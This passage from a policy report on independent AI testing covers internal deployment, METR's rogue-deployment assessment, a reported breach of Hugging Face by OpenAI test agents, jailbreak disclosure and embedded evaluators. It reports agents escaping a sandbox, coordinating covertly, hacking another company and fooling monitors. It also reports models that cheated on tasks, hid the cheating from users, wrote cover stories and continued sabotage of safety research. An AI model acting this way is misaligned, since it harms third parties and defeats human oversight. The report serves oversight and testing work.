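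At the time, OpenAI kept its snapshots available for only a few months. Chen and colleagues published their prompts and the models' answers, so others can recheck the scoring indefinitely. But once a snapshot is withdrawn, nobody outside the company can test it with a reworded question or an added control. The developer can keep the weights and continue testing, so only the developer can produce new evidence in a later dispute about an old model.

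The original emergent misalignment experiment will also become impossible to repeat once the last GPT-4o snapshots are gone in January 2027. If someone then fails to reproduce the effect in an open model, that won't show that the GPT-4o result was wrong. Testers of closed models should therefore run their controls while the snapshot is still available.

### Why internal use matters

Companies also use models they have never sold. Internal deployment is a company's use of a model for its own work, such as writing code or running experiments. The unsold models can be more capable than the public ones and may have access to the company's own systems. In a post that Axios quoted in July 2026, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluation organisation Apollo Research, argued that public release is no longer the important barrier to harm, because a misaligned model could do damage during training or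 internal tests.

METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, examined whether AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. The companies gave METR access to their best internal models, along with private information about the models' abilities, how the companies use and monitor AI, and the pace of progress. The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March.

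METR divided the question into means, motive and opportunity. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the findings:

- **Means.** Agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided that progress was cheap to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement and stealth.
- **Motive.** On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the work or appear to finish it. METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.
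- **Opportunity.** The companies' monitoring systems caught many harmful actions, but their quality varied and it was possible to disable or fool them.

Some of the evidence on monitoring came from a METR researcher who spent three weeks inside Anthropic pretending to be what 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* calls "an evil Claude". The researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. However, METR concluded that monitors that could read the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost immediately. Monitors had similar text to read from the most advanced models, which still had to reason in words on hard tasks.

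METR concluded that internal agents could plausibly have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. It expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

The four companies had no right to approve the public report, but they could remove or anonymise their own private information. METR mentioned such cuts only when it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It also left out some unflattering claims that it considered weakly supported and not very relevant, and avoided inviting comparisons between companies. The report is therefore better evidence about the industry as a whole than about any one company. A company could also withdraw silently before approving the release of its information, so readers can't tell whether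 another company joined and then left.

### The breach of Hugging Face

Less than four months after METR's assessment ended, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing its models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a specified vulnerability in a program to retrieve a secret string. To measure the models' full abilities, OpenAI had switched off its cyber classifiers. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

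Some of the 898 tasks may have been impossible, since OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of them before the breach. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for other ways to pass and found that they could leave one another messages in Artifactory, the software that supplied them with code packages. They also used a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reconstructed much of what followed. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They found that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. On 10 July one agent found Hugging Face login credentials that someone had exposed online. The next day agents ran their own code on Hugging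 Face's servers, and by 12 July they had high-level access to several groups of its machines.

In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) described the attack as an attempt to obtain the test's solutions, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the flags. The agents' written reasoning showed that they were mainly trying to learn how the automated scorer worked, because they expected it to check whether they had used the intended method. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

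Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes more than 17,000 recorded events, but the company couldn't tell from them which model had attacked it. Its investigators first tried to analyse the records with commercial frontier models, whose safeguards blocked the requests, so they used an open model instead.

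Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI's security system raised an alert on 19 July, and the next day the company connected its agents to the attack. It had missed earlier signs. An internal team had seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people who dealt with a related Artifactory failure in early July didn't understand how significant this was.

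### Could public testers have predicted it?

Public testers had no realistic way to discover this beforehand. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, but under very different conditions than customers get. Some agents had far larger reasoning budgets, and OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them at once inside its own network.

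ChatGPT's normal software and system prompt would also have hidden much of the tendency. After the breach, OpenAI tested how often a model compromises the systems around it while attempting ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with that software and prompt. An outsider might have found that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes cheats on hard tasks, as METR had found with o3, but not that agents could find one another through OpenAI's package software and organise an attack.

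OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it wasn't running them on these tests. Doing so was a more obvious remedy than more outside testing. OpenAI later calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate is somewhat generous, because OpenAI had improved the monitors using what it learned from the breach.

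Even the invited investigators saw only part of the episode. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine. OpenAI could also redact private information from their account, and it removed some details about how the research model had been trained and used. They couldn't question the research model because OpenAI had deactivated it. They did get about 1,300 transcripts with raw reasoning, far more than any customer could, but had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, so they couldn't rule out that it had misled them.

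OpenAI had started the agents itself, so the breach wasn't quite a rogue deployment in METR's sense. But hundreds of the agents then pursued a project nobody had authorised, and OpenAI took about a week to notice. METR's warning about the following months now looks well founded.

### Stronger models that stay inside

The gap between public and internal models may be growing. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They say that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believe the strongest can be released safely. The sources also described models that hid their reasoning or wrote misleading "cover stories" for the people monitoring them.

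Good public evidence supports the claim about capability. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped solve hundreds of mathematics problems. The claim about control is harder to assess. The Hugging Face breach makes it credible, but the article gives no test results, and its sources are anonymous employees who may not be typical, since they were worried enough to talk to a journalist. Checking the claim would require the kind of access inside the companies that their embedded assessors have.

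Some people want AI companies to keep future frontier models for internal use, and others want them to stop training new ones. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that the company might slow down or hold back. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could delay releases. If the companies do keep their best models to themselves, customers will be able to test only weaker ones and will learn less about the systems that pose the greatest risk.

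### What companies must disclose

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers developers' internal use of their own models. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they manage catastrophic risks from this use. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of those risks, normally every three months. The public has no right to see these summaries. The law requires a public report on a model only when the company releases that model.

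Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether the Hugging Face breach qualifies. Agents tampered with records of their own actions during a test, but the test was designed to measure hacking, not deception.

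The EU's AI Act applies mainly to models that a company places on the European market. Developers of the most powerful ones must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to regulators and provide technical documentation on request. The act generally exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. An internal model can still count as on the market if the company needs it to provide a product to others, or if its use affects people's rights. A model that runs part of a service for customers might therefore count, but a research prototype like OpenAI's probably wouldn't.

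Neither law clearly requires a company to tell the public that a particular internal model exists. OpenAI could probably have dropped GPT-6.1 Astra without explaining why.

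## Legal protection for testers and channels for reporting findings

Outsiders can test only the models that companies choose to sell, and the terms of service often forbid the requests that safety testers have to make. For example, a tester has to ask a model how to make a chemical weapon to find out whether it will explain, and the company may not realize that the repeated requests are part of a test.

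### What a tester risks

The most immediate risk is losing an account. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts over public-interest research. It detailed only one case, to keep the other researchers anonymous. The artist Reid Southen had shown that the image generator Midjourney produced what he called visual plagiarism. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning or explanation, gave no refunds, and blocked credit cards and email addresses, so continuing the work cost hundreds of dollars. Southen is one of the paper's authors, so the description is first-hand but gives only his side.

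Outsiders cannot check what the other suspended researchers were doing or whether they got their accounts back. The cases also date from early 2024 or before, so they are a poor guide to what companies do now. Enforcement was uneven even then, and Longpre and colleagues described OpenAI's as often lax. More recently, Franco sent tens of thousands of harmful requests to Anthropic's models and was able to finish his study.

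Fear of suspension may restrict more research than suspension itself. Colleagues told Longpre's team that some researchers chose milder topics or shared their results only with close contacts. This evidence is informal and leaves out anyone too worried to start, so it can't show how much research companies have deterred.

Testers also worry about two US laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets a company sue someone who uses its computers without authorisation or beyond what it authorised. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets it sue someone who bypasses a technical lock on copyrighted material, including software. Security researchers have faced claims under the first law, but the closest AI example in the 2024 paper is OpenAI's allegation that the New York Times "hacked" ChatGPT to gather evidence. The Times was already suing OpenAI, so that dispute is weak evidence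 of how a company would treat a university group.

### The safe-harbour proposal

A safe harbour is a promise to protect people who follow agreed rules. Longpre and colleagues asked AI companies to make two such promises.

The first is legal. A company would promise not to sue anyone for good-faith research under either law, and would waive any terms of service that forbade the work. In return, researchers would report flaws promptly, leave other people's data alone and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company couldn't be the sole judge of good faith, a power that Meta and Anthropic reserved in their policies at the time.

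The second promise, a technical one, is that the company would make reasonable efforts not to suspend researchers' accounts. This is harder to keep, because an attacker can claim to be a researcher. The paper suggests two kinds of review. Universities or nonprofits could approve researchers in advance, give them API keys that the company could trace, and take responsibility for any misuse. Alternatively, suspended researchers could appeal under published criteria, ideally to an independent reviewer. Advance approval would protect a study from interruption but might exclude hobbyists, who have no institution to vouch for them. Appeals could be open to everyone, though a study might stall while the researcher waited.

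Longpre and colleagues argue that a safe harbour would not help attackers, because it protects only people who can later show that they followed the rules. This argument is convincing for lawsuits, which come after the testing, but weaker for account suspensions, because the model may already have given an impostor a dangerous answer by the time a reviewer rejects their appeal. Advance approval is therefore safer for tests involving biological or chemical weapons.

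A company also can't protect testers from criminal law. Generating sexual images of children, for example, can be a crime whatever the purpose. Longpre and colleagues wanted governments to issue guidance and, where appropriate, create their own safe harbours for such tests.

### What has changed since 2024

Promises of legal protection have spread further than promises of technical protection. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting a safe harbour, according to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*. By then, OpenAI had read a draft of the proposal and extended its safe harbour to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic safety research.

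*Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 companies that build AI products. Of the 48 policies that mentioned AI flaws or AI products, 67% contained some form of safe harbour, compared with 18% of the other policies. But only 3 of the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaks accepted reports of them. A company can therefore promise not to sue researchers and still leave people who test for jailbreaks without clear protection.

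In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug bounties for other companies, tried to standardise the promise by announcing a Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor that companies can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). According to HackerOne's *Safe Harbor*, each programme still covers only what the company lists. It defines a safe harbour as authorisation for research and protection from legal action, without mentioning suspended accounts.

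In 2024, US copyright officials refused researchers an exemption from section 1201 to study biased, sexually explicit or infringing output from generative AI (Federal Register, 2024). The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office, concluded that an exemption wouldn't help because the researchers' difficulties came from companies' control over their own platforms, not from section 1201. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these decisions, disagreed. It thought the law wouldn't apply to most of the research but might apply to some prompts, and it believed academics who said the law had deterred them.

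The Copyright Office refused to grant an exemption from section 1201, but its reasoning still helped testers. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, the office clarified that three common techniques don't by themselves violate the section: using jailbreak prompts, opening a new account after a ban, and getting around rate limits. This is only the office's interpretation, and testers who use these techniques could still face claims under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The office's reasoning also supports the case for a technical safe harbour, since an exemption from copyright law can't restore a banned account.

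Officials reconsider these exemptions every three years. Petitions for the next round were due on 24 August 2026, so a new rule would normally follow in late 2027.

Computer-misuse law remains less settled. Since 2022 the US Justice Department's policy has been not to charge people for good-faith security research, but this doesn't prevent a company from suing. It is also unclear whether testing a model for bias or harmful advice counts as security research. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a bulletin for security researchers, describes a pending appeal in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, whose AI agent uses customers' own Amazon logins against Amazon's wishes. If the court decides that this exceeds authorised access, a model developer could more easily argue the same about a paying customer who runs forbidden tests. In Britain, reform of the Computer Misuse Act had stalled by July 2026, and the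 defence under discussion excluded bug-bounty hunting.

### How an AI flaw differs from a software bug

Security researchers routinely report software bugs to the company privately, give it time to write a patch and then publish. This process works less well for AI, partly because many AI flaws are statistical. A software bug usually recurs whenever someone repeats the same steps, whereas a jailbreak may work only one time in five. If the company tries that jailbreak five times, there is a 33% chance that every attempt fails, compared with about 1% for 20 tries. Five of the companies in Piao and colleagues' study excluded some AI flaws because they couldn't reproduce them reliably, but some of those flaws may have been real but intermittent.

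Models from several developers may also share a flaw, as Zou and colleagues showed when jailbreaks computed on open models worked on ChatGPT. A researcher who reports such a flaw to only one company leaves the others exposed. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) write in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that filling in forms to report it to a dozen organisations could take a day or more.

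Finally, a developer may never be able to fix the flaw completely. Google excluded jailbreaks from its bounty partly because full mitigation "may be completely infeasible". Barton-Cooper and Gleave object that developers can sometimes block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Both can be right, because blocking one class leaves others. The lack of a complete fix is a poor reason to refuse reports, but it makes publication riskier. Publishing a software bug does customers little harm once they have installed the patch, whereas a published jailbreak might work again after some rewording, or on another company's model.

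### Standard reports and a coordination centre

*General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025), a paper with 34 authors, proposes a reporting system designed for these problems. It describes a standard form that records the system tested, the time, the steps to reproduce the flaw and the policy it violates. For harmful output, the form should also include how often relevant prompts produce it. A company that knows a jailbreak worked in 12 of 60 attempts is less likely to dismiss it after failing to reproduce it five times.

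The proposal also includes safe harbours and "flaw bounties", which would pay for reports of safety problems as well as security ones. A Disclosure Coordination Center would pass each report to every affected developer, app maker and government agency. It would also decide how long to wait before telling the public, and handle companies' requests for more time. The CERT Coordination Center has done a similar job since 1988 for software vulnerabilities that affect several companies.

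The centre would need very good security because it would hold a valuable collection of working jailbreaks. It would also keep a dated record that no developer controlled, which matters because a company may have a legal reason not to acknowledge a report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a warning from legal scholars that documenting a model's risks could later help plaintiffs prove negligence. An independent record would make it harder for a developer to say it had missed a flaw in its next model if someone had reported the same flaw in the last one.

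Some of the same researchers released a first version of the reporting tool, FLARE-AI, on 1 July 2026. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had compared 12 existing reporting systems in *FLARE-AI* and found that only three accepted anonymous reports. OpenAI's bug-bounty form had seven fields, while a form run by MITRE, a nonprofit that catalogues attacks on AI, had 53. FLARE-AI requires six answers and asks further questions only when they are relevant. It then produces one report for several recipients. At launch it was a demonstration that could deliver reports to only a few organisations, so most testers still had to find another way to report their findings.

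### The routes in use

| Route | Who can use it | What the tester may publish | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private report by email | Anyone | Usually the tester's decision | The company may not respond |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounties for weapons-related jailbreaks | Accepted applicants | Nothing without the company's consent | Other affected developers may not find out |
| Anthropic's cyber programme for Fable 5 | Anyone | The findings, once the tester and Anthropic agree on timing | Unpaid, and limited to one kind of harm |
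| Immediate publication | Anyone | Everything | Attackers may learn the method before a fix |
| Report to a government | Anyone, in principle | Depends on the agency | The response is hard to predict |

Private reports are useful only if someone reads them. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Nine months later FAR.AI found dozens of universal jailbreaks in Grok 4.5. This doesn't show that xAI ignored the report or that his jailbreak still worked, but the company had at least been warned about the general problem. Google directs users to feedback buttons inside its products, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave found that these gave them no way to explain a jailbreak method.

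Bounties are more likely to get a report to the right people, but their confidentiality terms can silence testers indefinitely. Anthropic's programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear jailbreaks forbids participants to disclose even resolved flaws without consent. The confidentiality terms of OpenAI's equivalent cover "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Secrecy is sensible while a jailbreak still works, especially if it could help someone make a weapon. It is harder to justify once the company has fixed the problem, or when it stops a tester from warning another developer. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest keeping the prompts and harmful answers secret but letting researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix. They also want exceptions for telling governments and other affected companies.

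Anthropic's programme for Fable 5, which it runs through HackerOne, already comes close to this. The company announced it on 30 June 2026, at the end of the dispute over Amazon's report. Testers don't have to sign a confidentiality agreement, and they may report the same jailbreak to other companies. Anthropic also said it was creating a team to monitor its main reporting channels around the clock.

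Barton-Cooper and Gleave think Anthropic is more open about cyber jailbreaks than biological ones because of outside pressure, not the severity of the risk. The timing supports their view, but there is also a reasonable safety argument for treating the two differently. Defenders can patch software after learning about an attack, but nobody can withdraw instructions for a biological weapon. This argument justifies stricter secrecy about the instructions themselves, but not a permanent ban on saying that a flaw existed.

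Immediate publication avoids confidentiality terms and puts pressure on the company. When Pliny the Liberator posted screenshots from Fable 5 in June 2026, along with what SecurityWeek described as its alleged system prompt, others could at least examine the evidence. In July Pliny claimed to have a universal jailbreak but withheld the method, which kept it from attackers but also prevented other testers from checking the claim. It isn't clear that anyone has confirmed it since, so the claim is weak evidence about the model's safeguards. A tester could instead give the method to a trusted third party, who could confirm that it works without publishing it.

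Reporting to a government can get a much faster response, as the withdrawal of Fable 5 showed, but the tester has little control over what happens next. Official channels were also built for other problems. FLARE-AI's developers examined a form from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, that is meant for security incidents, has at least 18 required fields and doesn't allow anonymous reports. Anthropic has since promised to tell the US government about significant jailbreaks itself. That should make a direct report less necessary when Anthropic agrees that a jailbreak is significant, but a tester who disagrees with its assessment may still need another route.

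## Can outside testing after release replace independent access before it?

Inviting outsiders to test a model before launch takes up a developer's staff time, may delay the release and creates some risk of leaks. Customers test the released product anyway, and many of them pay to do it. A company could therefore argue that it only needs to launch carefully, keep a reporting channel open and let the public do the checking. That argument depends on five premises:

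1. The public version shows everything that matters about the model.
2. Outsiders can get as much out of it as invited testers can.
3. Problems come to light before they cause serious harm.
4. Enough competent people look in the right places.
5. Their findings lead to corrections.

If even one of these is false for a particular risk, public testing can't replace earlier access for that risk.

### What the public version shows

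Someone who misuses a model through an ordinary account faces the same safeguards as an outside tester, so tests of a version without safeguards can overstate the danger from customers. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that UK AISI has stressed that its capability tests don't necessarily reflect what the public can get. Products also change after launch, and tests that ended before launch can't cover the later versions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) explains that the company put a new version of GPT-5.6 Sol into ChatGPT on 6 August 2026 but kept the July launch version in Codex, its coding product.

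But unlike customers, a thief with the weights or an agent working inside the company might face few safeguards or none, and tests of the public version can miss the abilities they would have. For GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave some invited testers a "railfree" version, with the safeguards removed. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* says its scientists used this version to study the model's responses to biology questions with both peaceful and harmful uses. On each of SecureBio's knowledge benchmarks, Sol scored higher than any human specialist.

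Customers would also struggle to repeat UK AISI's cyber tests. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 failed to complete a simulated attack on an industrial control system because it got stuck on the ordinary IT steps that came before the control system. A safeguard might stop a customer's attempt well before that point, so the customer couldn't tell how far the model could have got without it. Digital Watch notes that the simulations had no active defenders, so even a success might overstate the danger of a real attack.

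Customers also see too little to judge a model's honesty. UK AISI gave GPT-5.6 Sol machine-learning tasks with instructions to aim for impossibly good scores. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the model often downplayed or omitted its cheating when it summarised its work for the user, though it described the same strategies as cheating in its reasoning. Customers get the final message and at most a summary of the reasoning, so they could easily miss this.

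### Two searches for jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol

GPT-5.6 Sol is also the best case for judging whether outsiders can elicit as much as invited testers. UK AISI and FAR.AI both looked for universal jailbreaks in it within a few weeks of each other. UK AISI found some in every round, often within hours, but FAR.AI found none.

| | UK AISI | FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|
| When | Several rounds before general release on 9 July 2026 | Week of 13 July |
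| Access | The safety monitor's reasoning, the exact policy wording and live classifier labels | The ordinary customer API |
| Attacks | New jailbreaks each round, as OpenAI responded to earlier ones | 1,500 fixed combinations of known techniques |
| Tasks | Included long agent tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits | Single requests, some with scripted follow-ups |
| Universal jailbreaks | Found in cybersecurity in every round | None in any of five danger areas |

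Access wasn't the only difference between UK AISI's testing and FAR.AI's. OpenAI worked to reproduce and block each jailbreak that UK AISI reported, so FAR.AI probably tested a better-defended system. Those defenses can't fully explain the gap, because UK AISI expected more testing to find similar jailbreaks.

The choice of attacks probably matters more. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks and did not test the models as agents. The same split had appeared with GPT-5.5: according to The Decoder, UK AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, while FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for that model either. Fixed attacks seem to miss weaknesses that UK AISI's experts can find fairly reliably in OpenAI's models.

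Access may still explain much of UK AISI's speed. Suppose a jailbreak must get past three layers of safeguards, and the tester has ten possible disguises for each layer, only one of which works. A tester who can see which layer blocked an attempt can solve the layers one at a time, in at most 30 attempts. A customer who sees only a refusal might have to try all 1,000 combinations. A program can send 1,000 requests quickly, but OpenAI may restrict or ban an account that keeps triggering its monitors.

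Access doesn't guarantee that a tester will find the jailbreaks. OpenAI knows its safeguards better than any outsider does, and it used more than 700,000 hours of computing time on high-end chips to search for universal jailbreaks automatically. With the best one, the model solved 10% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark at first and none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, but UK AISI found others.

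FAR.AI's choice of attacks probably explains more of the gap than its lack of access, though nobody has measured the two effects separately. To do so, FAR.AI could run adaptive attacks on the same version through an ordinary account, and UK AISI could repeat its search without the extra feedback. FAR.AI warned in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* that its result was "not a certificate of safety", and UK AISI's results are a reason to take that warning seriously.

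### When good access doesn't produce a measurement

METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol with access to its raw reasoning and the railfree version, but still couldn't reliably estimate its time horizon, the length of task, in hours of human work, that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR counted the attempts in which Sol cheated.

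| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range the tasks can measure |

METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other models, but based this on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. Access therefore helped METR reach a conclusion more than it helped METR measure the model. Outsiders would have had the same trouble with the tasks, and without the raw reasoning they might have missed some of the cheating and reported a much longer horizon. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that these capabilities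 were also getting harder to measure in the public models METR tested.

### Whether problems surface in time

OpenAI's threat model somewhat supports the idea that outsiders can find problems before anyone gets badly hurt. OpenAI argues that a serious cyberattack takes dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model, so an attacker who needs a new jailbreak for each exchange will lose time and may get caught. Users have also noticed some failures quickly, including GPT-4o's sycophancy.

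Some of UK AISI's jailbreaks kept working throughout long agent tasks, so an attacker using one wouldn't need a new jailbreak at each step. OpenAI's monitoring also missed some high-risk cases in a deliberately difficult set of examples, catching 94.8% of those in biology but only 80.6% of those in cyber.

A more basic problem is that release gives attackers the same access as testers, while testing before release gives the invited testers a head start. If 90 testers and 10 attackers search equally hard for the same jailbreak after release, an attacker will find it first about 10% of the time. That might be acceptable for a jailbreak that produces insults, but not for one that helps someone build a biological weapon.

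Some harm also happens before a model is released. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing the final version of a model couldn't have caught the Hugging Face breach, which arose much earlier in development. In September, Fried and Sabin reported other problems of this kind in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026). Apollo's argument applies to traditional pre-release testing as well as public testing, because both start too late. Apollo concludes that evaluators need to work inside the company with an employee's access. It has an interest in that conclusion, since it was trying to become an embedded evaluator, but its point about timing is correct.

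### Who looks, and where

Public testers are more numerous and varied than invited testers, who often have a narrow brief. For example, OpenAI asked the four private organisations that attacked GPT-5.6's safeguards to concentrate on universal jailbreaks. Nobody is known to have looked for emergent misalignment before academics found it by accident.

Developers can now imitate some of this variety before launch. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, replaced the last answer in each with one from GPT-5.6 Sol, and had software label the new answers. The simulation predicted that the share of answers with forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07%. When OpenAI checked the method by simulating GPT-5.5, the forecasts were typically within a factor of 1.2 of the real rates. But replacing only the last answer can't show how a conversation would have developed if Sol had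 written every answer, which matters because Bing's chatbot went wrong in long conversations.

Having many outside testers helps less with risks that few of them think to test. UK AISI put Sol in situations where sabotage of AI safety research had already begun. The model actively continued the sabotage in about 1% of runs, and in 76% of those cases it discussed the sabotage in its reasoning but didn't tell the user. A tester who ran the experiment 1,000 times would get about ten cases, and without the reasoning text might overlook seven or eight of them. UK AISI found no confirmed sabotage when it didn't prompt any. A hobbyist would have little reason to look for such a rare tendency and a poor chance of seeing it.

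### From finding to fix

Publicity can make a company act quickly. Some of OpenAI's own testers raised doubts about the sycophantic GPT-4o update before launch, but the company released it anyway, then withdrew it within days. An invited tester bound by a confidentiality agreement can't apply public pressure.

Problems are usually easier to fix before launch, because the company doesn't have to take anything away from customers. The four private organisations began testing GPT-5.6's safeguards on 3 June, and OpenAI reports that it had addressed all their findings by launch. Someone who tests a model after release may get no reply from the company, as happened when Barton-Cooper emailed xAI.

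Invited testing doesn't guarantee a fix, however. OpenAI released Sol even though UK AISI expected to find more jailbreaks like the ones it had reported. With GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated its safeguards after UK AISI got past them in six hours, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking the final version, so the product customers were using still had to be tested.

Outside testing after release therefore cannot replace independent access before it for several of the most serious risks, especially dangerous abilities that safeguards hide and risks from models the company never releases. The case for replacement is strongest for faults that ordinary users can see and the company can reverse, such as flattery or a poor tone.

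### What invited testers give up

Special access comes with conditions as well as short test windows. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR had an informal understanding that the staff would check only for confidential information, and it didn't change its conclusions or tone in response to their review. But OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on private information. METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

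Redactions can also prevent readers from checking a conclusion. Between August and October 2026, METR spent 11 weeks studying how far AI was accelerating research at Anthropic. Its main estimate was that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis (summarised in Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. This is plausible, but the public has to trust both organisations.

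Even so, METR learned and published things that no customer could have discovered. It used a private version of Anthropic's report and other internal data for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but it thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill can still disagree with it in public, though nobody can count the unpublished disagreements.

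### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

Both companies have since offered some evaluators internal access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive employee-like access. According to a Ukrainian news report (Sizov, 2026), the six METR researchers get company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues.

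Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and model architectures. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. During the earlier 11-week study, Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public, so the heavy redactions from that study are a poor guide to how the new terms will work.

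OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects many of the terms. Two of the assessors published their own accounts: Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

| Assessor at OpenAI | Task | Access | Publication |
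|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly try to undermine control over them | Six people for four months, with selected models, training checkpoints and monitoring records | Two reports; OpenAI may redact confidential information, but not just because it is unfavourable |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's alignment tests work | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and their raw reasoning | Its own report, minus redactions and any results on internal-only models |
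| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Samples of checkpoints, test transcripts and monitoring records | Independent, within OpenAI's confidentiality rules |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Models' internal signals | Some findings, but mainly advice for OpenAI's researchers |

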